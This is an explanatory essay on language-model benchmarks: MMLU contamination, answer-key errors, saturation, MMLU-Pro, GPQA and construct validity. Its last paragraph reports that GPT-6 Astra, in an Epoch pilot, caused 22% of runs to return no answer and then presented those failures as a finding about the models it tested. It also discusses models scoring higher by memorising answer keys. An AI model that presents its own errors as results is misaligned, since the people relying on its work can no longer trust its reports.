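| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | −14.6 | None |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 70.4% | −16.1 | 2nd to 3rd |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | −17.5 | 3rd to 5th |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.3% | 71.6% | −13.7 | 4th to 2nd |
| Phi-4 | 84.8% | 67.8% | −17.0 | 5th to 6th |
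| Qwen2 72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | −18.6 | 6th to 8th |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.0% | 68.9% | −13.1 | 7th to 4th |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.8% | 65.5% | −16.3 | 8th to 7th |

Most of the drop can't be attributed to contamination, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions. They also measured how GPT-4o's score changed with each step:

| Questions | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% |
| New questions, unchanged | 79.8% |
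| Reworded | 78.6% |
| Reworded, with shuffled options | 77.9% |
| Reworded and shuffled, with some options replaced | 73.4% |

The first 8.2 points are the gap between two different sets of questions, so they reflect differences in difficulty as well as any contamination of MMLU. The last 4.5 points come from replacing answer options, which makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. Only rewording and shuffling leave the difficulty roughly the same, and together they lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points.

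When the team applied the same changes to MMLU itself, GPT-4o's accuracy fell further than it did on the new questions. This comparison is more telling because it holds the changes constant, and it suggests that the model relied more on remembered wording and options in MMLU. However, MMLU's questions may also be more sensitive to the changes for other reasons.

The changes in rank may have several causes. Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3 70B by 4.3 points on MMLU, but the two tied on MMLU-CF. Contamination could explain this, but so could differences in how the models were tested. For instance, the paper's MMLU score for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B was measured with chain of thought, while the MMLU-CF scores were not. The benchmarks also have different mixes of subjects, and computer science makes up 13% of MMLU-CF.

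"Contamination-free" is also too strong a description. The questions came from public websites, so models may have been trained on the originals. Singh's experiment and the one by Yang and colleagues both show that rewording a question does not cancel the effect of training on the original. Keeping half the test secret prevents developers from training on the exact final questions, but not on their sources.

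### When exposure fades

A test question in the training data does not always raise a model's final score, because the model can forget it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, into the training data. They held out other questions from the same benchmarks to measure how well each model did on questions it had not seen.

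The effect was large in models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the Chinchilla ratio, named after a DeepMind model), which had little other text to learn from. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52.1% on questions it had not seen, 67.6% on those it had seen four times, and 95.4% on those it had seen 144 times.

More training on new text removed the effect. In another experiment, the team inserted the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, then continued training for five times the Chinchilla amount of data. By the end, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones.

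Bordt and colleagues also added four copies each of four benchmarks, though not MMLU, to the training data of a larger model, OLMo-7B. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk to about 2 points.

Many recent models train on far more than the Chinchilla amount of data, and Llama 3 70B used over ten times as much. A few copies of MMLU early in such a model's training may have no measurable effect on its score. This would fit a result from *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, in which models did noticeably better on contaminated questions from HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, but not on those from MMLU.

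We can't assume that every model forgets the test questions it saw in training. Bordt and colleagues found that models remembered questions best when the copies were spread throughout training, as they might be if the same pages recur across the web. Models also did not fully forget the questions when they trained repeatedly on the same text instead of new text. The experiments did not cover reworded questions or the later stages of training, such as instruction tuning, after which a model has little time to forget. ERNIE's recitations show that a model released in 2026 can still remember long stretches of a test.

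The number of contaminated questions is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated, because inflation also depends on how many copies of each question are in the training data and when the model sees them during training. Outsiders rarely know either.

### HELM's record and the cost of openness

The HELM team listed known contamination alongside its 2022 results, separating strong evidence from weak. The team could not inspect most models' training data, so the list relied largely on what developers had published. For example, BigScience had disclosed that it trained T0++ on data from several of HELM's scenarios, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The list warns readers about particular results, but it favors secretive developers, because a model may lack an entry only because its developer disclosed nothing.

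HELM publishes every prompt and completion, which makes the problem slightly worse by putting more copies of the test questions on the web. For MMLU the extra harm is probably small, since the questions and answers were already public. The policy also has substantial benefits, because it lets outsiders find answers that the software graded wrongly, run paired comparisons between models, and check the answer key. For a new test, the same policy would give developers a complete set of questions to train on.

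Developers can't easily train on private test questions, and Artificial Analysis now favors them. But readers have to trust the organization that holds the test to have a correct answer key, grade fairly and treat all developers alike. Microsoft, for example, holds the private half of MMLU-CF and also develops Phi-4, one of the models ranked on that benchmark.

Test questions are also hard to keep secret. Testing a closed model usually requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that restricted tests can also leak when developers combine datasets or train one model on another's output.

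Replacing the questions regularly is another defense. Yang and colleagues recommend one-time exams, like programming competitions. Questions then have less time to leak, but new ones are expensive, and scores from different editions are not directly comparable unless testers measure how difficulty has changed.

MMLU-CF's division into a public and a secret half is a good compromise. Outsiders can inspect 10,000 questions for errors, while models are scored on the other 10,000. Comparing a model's scores on the two halves can also reveal whether it has seen the public questions. Before the public half was released, 96% of the differences between these scores were below one percentage point, so a later model that does several points better on the public half has probably seen those questions. The comparison would not reveal contamination if both halves leaked, or if a developer trained on the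 websites from which both came.

HELM could use the same division for future tests if volunteers or another group revived its leaderboards. It could publish full prompts and completions for the public half, but only a list of which numbered questions each model got right for the secret half. Readers could still run paired comparisons without seeing the secret questions, although they would have to trust the answer key.

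## Saturation, wrong answer keys and harder replacements

A test can stop being useful even if no model has ever seen its questions, because models may simply become good enough to answer nearly all of them. The best MMLU scores rose from below 50% to above 93% in under five years, although the testing procedure changed along the way:

| Date | Model | Score | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Five-shot, no reasoning |
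| September 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | No solved examples, after training on other question sets |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Five-shot |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.04% | 32 chains of thought with routing |
| December 2023 | GPT-4, run by Microsoft | 90.10% | Many calls per question, combined |
| July 2025 | o3 | 93.3% | Zero-shot chain of thought |

GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher on MMLU than GPT-3 had 30 months earlier, with both models tested five-shot. The best score rose only another 6.9 points in the next 28 months, and some of that gain came from a change in procedure, since o3 reasons at length before it answers. Scores for direct answers hardly improved at first. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4o at 87.2% without chain of thought, less than a point above GPT-4's score from the previous year.

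The July 2025 figure is the highest in OpenAI's simple evals, and newer models often have no official score. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models have passed 90%, but OpenAI published no MMLU score for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic published none for Claude Opus 5. The paper adds that a developer may leave out a test because of cost or marketing, not only because it is saturated.

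### When a test stops separating models

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when two conditions hold: the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from measurement error, and the scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which better models may end. By this definition, scores above 90% don't by themselves make a test saturated. If one model scores 91% and another 96% on 14,000 questions, the test still separates them easily.

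MMLU scores had stagnated by mid-2024. Wang and colleagues reported that the latest models from several companies all scored between 86% and 87%, and suggested that faulty questions were limiting their scores. But o3 later scored about 6 points higher, so the earlier models had not reached the benchmark's ceiling.

The differences between the leading models' MMLU scores were larger than the sampling error but smaller than the effect of the prompt. When two models score about 87% on the full MMLU, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.4 points, so a gap of 1 point is statistically significant. But Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that the choice of prompt typically moved a model's score by 4 to 5 points, and in one case by 11.

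Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into an index between 0 and 1, based on the gap between the first and fifth models:

saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. To keep very large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so MMLU's 14,042 questions count as about 118. Suppose the first model scores 88.7% and the fifth 86.5%. The standard error of the gap is then 4.3 points and the index is 0.77, whereas using all 14,042 questions would give a standard error of 0.4 points and an index of practically zero.

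The square root is an arbitrary choice, but it gives a sensible answer for MMLU, because scores vary by about 4.3 points with the prompt and adding questions doesn't reduce that variation. The index is better for comparing tests than for labeling any one of them. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of their 60 benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level on a five-level scale, though their order changed little.

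Under the study's preferred version of the saturation formula, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

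### Rechecking the answer key

To tell how close a model is to MMLU's ceiling, we need to know how many of the questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 people recheck 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects. They published the 5,700 labeled questions as MMLU-Redux.

The annotators first judged whether each question and its options were clear. They then checked how many options were correct and whether the answer key matched. Where possible, they found the question's original source and compared its answer with MMLU's, but they could overrule both. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks or on government websites.

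| Type of error | Estimated share of MMLU | Example or likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% | An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that is missing |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | One option from the source became two |
| No correct option | 0.62% | The correct option disappeared when someone cut five options to four |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | Two options mean the same thing |
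| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% | The source gives B, but MMLU gives C |
| Total | 6.49% | |

The total weights each subject by its number of questions. It is based on a sample of 100 questions per subject, so its 95% margin of error is about one point either way.

Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions, including 33 wrong answer keys. Many of the wrong keys were for easy questions, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when MMLU's creators extracted the answers from a textbook. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25, professional law 18 and human sexuality 17. The annotators found no errors in nine subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

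Professional law affects the overall score more than virology does because it is much larger. If 18% of its 1,534 questions are faulty, it has about 276 faulty questions, or 30% of all the errors in MMLU, compared with about 95 in virology. Most of the faulty law questions have more than one correct option.

Some of these labels are matters of judgment. Three annotators labeled the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question had an error was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

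In 2024, language models were not yet good enough to take over the work of finding faulty questions. Claude 3 Opus, with relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt, found 83% of them, but most of the questions it flagged were fine. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) instead looks for suspicious patterns in the probabilities that models assign to the options. Among 373 questions that were also in MMLU-Redux, each of its signals caught two to four of the nine that experts had marked as faulty.

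### Whether the errors change the ranking

Gema and colleagues scored ten leading models on five error-prone subjects, using all the questions and then only the sound ones. In virology, the models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions and between 86% and 93% on the sound ones, so the answer key had made them look much worse at the subject than they were.

The paper also reports large changes in rank, but the evidence for these is weak. Its main example is Llama 3.1 405B, which moved from 16th to first in virology. But it was 16th among all the models on a HELM leaderboard and first among only ten. Within those ten, it moved from eighth to a four-way tie for first. The sample also had only 43 sound virology questions, and the best models answered just three more correctly than the worst.

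Some of the changes can't be due to the answer key. GPT-4's score in human sexuality fell from 91% on all 131 questions to 43% on the 83 sound questions in the sample. It got about 12 questions wrong in the full subject, so it must have got at least 71 of those 83 right, or 86%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 37% to 94] in the same subject, which the answer key can't explain for a similar reason. The two scores for each model probably came from different sets of answers or from an error in processing them.

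An error in the answer key usually lowers every capable model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. The errors in MMLU are a good reason to distrust its virology score, but they probably had little effect on which model ranked first on the full test.

### The highest score without knowing the key

If a share e of the questions has a wrong key, a model that always chooses the correct option loses all of those questions and scores

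ceiling = 1 − e

With the 1.42% of questions where the key names the wrong option, the ceiling is 98.6%. If the model lost every faulty question, it would be 93.5%. The true figure lies between these, because a model can still match the key on an ambiguous question. It has an even chance if two options are correct and one chance in four if none is. When a question is badly worded, the model may have to guess, or it may always work out what the author meant:

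| Type of error | Share | Chance of matching the key | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% | 0 | 1.42 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Several correct options | 1.54% | 50% | 0.77 |
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | 25% to 100% | 0 to 2.18 |

On these assumptions, a perfect model would score between 95.2% and 97.3%. o3 scored 93.3%, about 2 to 4 points below that ceiling. Its 6.7% error rate is close to the total share of faulty questions, but its errors were probably not all on those questions.

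*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) estimates ceilings differently, by fitting an S-shaped curve to the best score over time and finding where it levels off. This gives a ceiling of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a hard science test on which models have since scored over 96%. The curve shows where progress was slowing, but models may be able to score higher.

A model that scores above the ceiling must be choosing the answer key's option on many questions where that option is wrong. Knowledge of the subject would lead to a different answer, so the model most likely learned the key from its training data. It could also have learned the same misconception that the question writer had, or the annotators could be mistaken.

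Even if a model's overall score is well below 99%, a tester can check whether it has learned the wrong keys by scoring it on only the questions that have them. A knowledgeable model that hasn't learned those keys should match almost none of them. The virology results suggest that the leading models of 2024 had not learned them. A model could score 67% in virology without matching any wrong keys, and all ten models scored 60% or less.

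Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, and suggest that these models may have memorized the answers. But 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty logic questions have several correct options, so a model could often match the answer key on those without having seen it.

### How MMLU-Pro was made

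Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro to make MMLU harder and to remove its faulty questions. They merged the 57 subjects into 14, tested eight small models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and discarded any question that more than four models answered correctly. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42%. It cut 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions.

MMLU-Pro also includes problems from a website for science and engineering students and from two existing datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench. Many of these had a worked solution but no answer options, so GPT-4 Turbo extracted a short answer and wrote three wrong ones. It then wrote six more wrong options for each question, bringing the total to ten.

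Experts reviewed the results in two rounds. In the first, they checked the answers and removed questions that lacked information, needed a picture or did not suit the multiple-choice format. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged supposedly wrong options that might be correct, and the experts checked them. Removing these options left 17% of the questions with fewer than ten. The final test has 12,032 questions with an average of 9.47 options, so random guessing scores about 11%.

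The review was especially necessary because filtering for difficulty concentrates errors. A question with a wrong answer key looks hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. If all the faulty questions in MMLU had survived the filter, their share would have risen from 6.5% to about 11%. Among the questions taken from MMLU, the experts found 350 wrong answers and 385 bad questions, together about 9% of the MMLU questions that passed the filter.

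Gema and colleagues note that some mistakes from MMLU persist in MMLU-Pro. Wang and colleagues examined 120 MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o had got wrong and attributed 2% of the errors to wrong answer keys. Since GPT-4o got 27.4% of the test wrong, this suggests that about 0.5% of MMLU-Pro questions have a wrong key, but that estimate depends on two or three questions. If it is roughly right, MMLU-Pro has a higher ceiling than MMLU.

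### What MMLU-Pro changed

Every model scored much lower on MMLU-Pro. The table gives scores with chain of thought and shows how much this added compared with answering directly:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Gain from chain of thought on MMLU | Gain on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 72.6% | +1.5 | +19.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 63.7% | −0.2 | +15.3 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.4% | 55.7% | +1.4 | +8.2 |
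| Llama 3 8B | 62.7% | 35.4% | −3.9 | +3.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 33.7% | −3.6 | +6.7 |

Fewer lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. If GPT-4o knew the same share of answers but had to guess among ten options instead of four, its score would fall by about 2 points, rather than the 16 it actually lost. By the same calculation, fewer lucky guesses account for about 7 of the 29 points that Gemma 7B lost. Gemma was also one of the eight models that Wang and colleagues used to filter the questions, so they had removed many that it could answer.

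On MMLU, chain of thought made little difference to the stronger models and made the weaker ones worse, but it helped all five models on MMLU-Pro. This is good evidence that the new test requires more reasoning. Of 120 GPT-4o errors, Wang and colleagues attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

MMLU-Pro also separated the top models better. With chain of thought, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU, which is less than the 4 to 5 points that a score typically moved when the prompt changed. On MMLU-Pro it led by 8.9 points, and changing the prompt moved scores by only about 2 points, or 3.7 at most.

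### MMLU-Pro and GPQA in 2026

By April 2026, MMLU-Pro had largely lost its advantage. Price Per Token, a website that compares models, republishes MMLU-Pro results from Artificial Analysis. On April 3, Gemini 3 Pro led with 89.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 89.5% and Gemini 3 Flash with 89.0%. The fifth entry had 88.2%. The 1.6-point gap between first and fifth is about four standard errors, so sampling error doesn't explain it, but it is smaller than the usual effect of changing the prompt. The formula from Akhtar and colleagues gives a saturation index of 0.87, which counts as high.

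GPQA was another replacement for tests like MMLU. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields scored 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access, while experts in the question's field scored 65%. GPQA Diamond, the version that developers usually report, has the 198 hardest questions, which both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

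GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out in November 2023. Later scores rose quickly:

| Period | Highest score | Fifth-highest score | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 87.7% (Grok 4) | 82.9% (GLM 4.6) | 7.0 points |
| April 2026 | 94.4% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 93.6% (GPT-5.5) | 4.7 points |

The first row uses scores collected by Akhtar and colleagues, and the second uses developers' own scores, as listed in There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*. By April 2026, the gap between first and fifth place was less than two questions. If we compare only the percentages, chance could explain the gap in both periods.

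Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* has since ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. The same model scored 96.1% at a higher effort setting. The page compares these results with the experts' 65%, but the experts' score is for the full set of 448 questions. Experts would presumably do better on Diamond, because it contains only questions that experts had already answered correctly.

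GPQA Diamond is hard, but it has too few questions to rank models of similar ability precisely. Even when models scored around 50%, two of them had to differ by about 10 points for the gap to be statistically significant, unless the analysis compared their answers question by question.

### What a saturated test is still good for

A test can still separate weaker models after it stops separating the best ones. The 202 models on the MMLU-Pro list average 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so most of them are well below the ceiling. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analyzed how 1,000 open models, with 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, answered every MMLU test question. They estimated each question's difficulty separately from two random halves of the models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. MMLU therefore gives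 consistent information about open models.

A single MMLU score can be a poor basis for choosing a model. Paquin and Jain found that picking the top 50 models by overall score instead of by STEM score would replace about 22% of the list. A developer who needs a small model for technical work should look at the STEM subjects separately.

MMLU also remains useful to developers some way behind the frontier. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Indian models have their strongest published results on MMLU and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Frontier developers have largely stopped reporting both, which makes it harder to measure the gap between Indian and frontier models.

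The best reason to keep MMLU is to check a model against its own earlier versions, during training or after a change that makes it cheaper to run, to see whether anything has broken. The prompt and the answer key stay the same in both runs, so most of their flaws cancel out. MMLU's size also keeps the noise between runs low. Given the variation in the Olmo 3 tests, a drop of about 0.6 points on MMLU would stand out, whereas a drop on GPQA would have to be about 4 points. But a stable MMLU score can't show that the model is still as good at tasks harder than those in MMLU.

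Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test validly measures a well-defined skill, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered it. For MMLU, that skill would be choosing answers to exam questions.

### How long harder exams last

Replacing MMLU with harder exams did restore the ranking of top models, but each replacement kept it for less time:

| Test | Best score at release | Scores when the top models had bunched together | Time between |
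|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.9% (September 2020) | 86% to 89% (June 2024) | 45 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 39% (November 2023) | 83% to 88% (late 2025) | About 24 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.6% (June 2024) | About 90% (January 2026) | 19 months |

These dates are approximate. The end date for MMLU-Pro is when Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index. MMLU-Pro was short-lived partly because it started with much less room for improvement than the other two.

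More recent tests suggest the trend is real. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. For a while, these gaps were large enough to rank the models clearly. Later in the year, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra and described the test as saturated.

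Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has lasted longer. Akhtar and colleagues gave it an index of 0.22, or low saturation, with 11.4 points between the first and fifth models. But frontier models gained 30 points on it in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. By June 2026, the best result listed by AI Stats was 64.7%, from Claude Mythos Preview with tools, and the fifth was 58.4%. That gap is well beyond sampling error, but the developers reported the scores themselves and may have used different setups.

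Some common remedies for saturation may not help much. Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private tests, or between multiple-choice and free-response tests. The comparison of public and private tests is weak because only four tests were private. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had a saturation index of 0.99 because only 1.1 points separated its top five models. Those models scored only about 79%, so scores had stagnated below the maximum even with fresh questions of the same kind. Tests written by experts held up better than others of a similar age.

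Models can also score close together because they are about equally good. The AI Index Report describes this on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the best models from the top four companies were within 22 points of each other on Arena's Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A model rated 22 points above another wins only about 53% of the votes between them. A harder exam may reveal differences in particular skills between models this close, but it may not produce a clear overall winner.

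## What a high score predicts outside the test

MMLU scores might not show which model understands language best, or which one a law firm should use, even if the answer key were perfect, no model had seen the questions, and the best models still got a third of them wrong. Under those conditions, the scores would reliably show which model answers MMLU questions best.

### Construct validity

Nobody can measure intelligence or language understanding directly. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by dividing a benchmark into the phenomenon it is supposed to measure, the task the model does, and the metric that scores the result. In MMLU, the phenomenon is language understanding, the task is answering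 four-option exam questions, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key.

A test has content validity if its questions cover all the important parts of what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, for example in a job. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 should agree to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity requires them to agree less with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test agreed just as closely with a reading test, its scores might only show that some models are better at everything.

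### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then chose 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each one.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
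|---|---|
| The paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The paper compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

A single expert did the main review of most papers, so some of these figures depend on one reader's judgment. When two experts read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The share of contested definitions is therefore approximate, but whether a paper reports a statistical test is easier to establish. The review also shows how well researchers argue for their benchmarks, and a paper that never mentions validity may still describe a valid test.

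### Does MMLU measure language understanding?

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for new benchmarks. MMLU predates them, but they are a useful way to examine the claim in its name:

| Recommendation | How MMLU compares |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | "Language understanding" is broad, and the score mixes recall, reading and reasoning |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Scores also depend on matching answers to letters and following the format |
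| Use representative questions | Students collected questions that were free online, mostly in English and often about the United States |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused material | The paper names its sources, but most questions come from exams for people |
| Prepare for contamination | All the answers are public |
| Use statistics | The test is large, but developers often report scores without error bars |
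| Analyze errors | The paper examines weak subjects, calculation and overconfidence |
| Justify validity | The paper argues that earlier tests left out specialist subjects |

MMLU does best on error analysis and worst on contamination, but the first recommendation matters most because the "U" in MMLU stands for "Understanding". A model can understand every word of a question about an implied warranty and still get it wrong because it doesn't know the Uniform Commercial Code, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of poor understanding. A right answer isn't conclusive evidence of good understanding either, because the model may have memorized the question.

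The best argument for calling MMLU a test of language understanding is that knowledge is part of understanding. A reader who knows no medicine will miss much of what a clinical report means, however good their grammar. This is a good reason to include medicine in the test, but not to treat subject knowledge as all there is to understanding. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a phenomenon separately. MMLU gives separate scores for subjects such as law and medicine, but it doesn't score knowledge and comprehension separately.

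Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a generally valid test of mathematics at that level, but they want more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. Similarly, MMLU is a reasonable measure of how well a model answers academic and professional exam questions in English, but a much less certain measure of language understanding.

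Exams written for people rely on assumptions that may not hold for models. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also read a long contract, ask a client for missing facts and notice when a deadline has passed. The exam doesn't need to test all of these skills, because they tend to go together in people who have been through law school. Models learn differently, so a model could pass the same exam without those skills.

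### How closely benchmark scores agree

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, and found an average correlation of 0.675 between tests. For comparison, the paper cites a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions exams meant to measure much the same thing. Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, co-wrote the paper.

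Ren and colleagues then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the chat models. For 27 base models, the share was 78.3%. The figure for chat models follows mostly from the average correlation between tests. If every pair of the 12 tests had a correlation of 0.675, the combination would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70%, of the variation.

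A latent factor model is a simple explanation for this pattern. It treats each score as partly due to a factor that all the tests share and partly due to something specific to the test:

score of model i on test j = λ_j × f_i + e_ij

Here f_i is model i's level on the common factor, λ_j is how strongly test j reflects that factor, and e_ij covers both measurement error and skills used only in that test. If the scores and the factor are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λ values. Two tests with λ = 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81.

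The common factor may largely reflect how much computing power a developer used for training, rather than a single ability inside the models. The chat models Ren and colleagues studied ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and larger models trained on more text tend to improve at many things at once.

#### HELM Long Context and HELM Capabilities

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between its leaderboard, which tests models on very long inputs, and the more general HELM Capabilities. GPT-4.1 came first on both. This suggests that a general ranking can predict results on a kind of task it doesn't include.

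The comparison has only 11 models, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.98. Mai and Attia chose models with strong results on HELM Capabilities, so the relationship may not hold for weaker ones. The models came from five companies, and most companies still contributed several sizes, down to GPT-4.1 nano. Much of the agreement may therefore come from smaller models doing worse on both leaderboards. The models in second to fifth place on Long Context were only 0.011 apart, so their order is mostly chance.

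Individual tests within HELM Long Context agree less consistently. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation between answering questions from one passage and from several is about 0.84. The correlation between answering multiple-choice questions about novels and summarizing novels is only about 0.44, although both tests require a model to follow a long plot. Each test had 100 inputs, and the noise from such small samples lowers the correlations. Averaging five tests cancels some of the noise and some of the differences in skill, which helps two leaderboards agree even when their individual tests disagree.

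*HELMET*, a Princeton project unrelated to HELM, tested 59 long-context models and found low correlations between its seven categories of task. Most of the models got perfect scores at finding one planted fact in a long text, but these scores poorly predicted their results on more realistic tasks. It is therefore still useful to test a model on the long documents it will have to handle, even when two leaderboards have a correlation of 0.90.

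#### Why agreement weakens at the top

A test can order models well over a wide range of ability and still be little help in choosing between the best few. Suppose two tests both have λ = 0.9, so their correlation is 0.81 across all models. Now take a group of frontier models whose levels on the common factor vary only a fifth as much. The part specific to each test still varies as before, and the correlation falls to

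(0.81 × 0.2²) / (0.81 × 0.2² + 0.19) ≈ 0.15

The models now differ mainly in ways that the two tests don't both measure, though neither test has become worse. The problem is greater on MMLU because the best models are also close to the maximum score.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch AI results in which GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and sets a record of 170 in mathematics, but trails by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Someone choosing a model to write code would do better to look at the software engineering score than the overall one.

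### Exam scores and human preferences

Ren and colleagues also compared their capability score, which combines all 12 tests, with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 0.62, nearly as high as the correlations between the capability tests themselves. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the model with the higher capability score would also rank higher in the votes in about 72% of pairs. Exam-style tests were therefore a fair guide to popularity among those models, most of which were far apart in ability. The correlation may differ for MMLU alone.

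The correlation was higher (0.79) for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that language models grade. AI graders may put more weight on correctness, while people also respond to tone and length and can miss a factual error.

A high score doesn't guarantee that people will like using a model. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first or second on several composite indices, but *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most user feedback was negative. Mowshowitz, a commentator who collects reactions to new models, describes Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. One writer gathered these comments, so they don't show what the average user thinks. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged at the launch that the company had more to do to make the new models nice to work with.

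### Exam scores and real work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee would have, and made one attempt at each task without human help.

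*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An exam question would not have revealed this mistake, because the person who writes the question has already designed the experiment.

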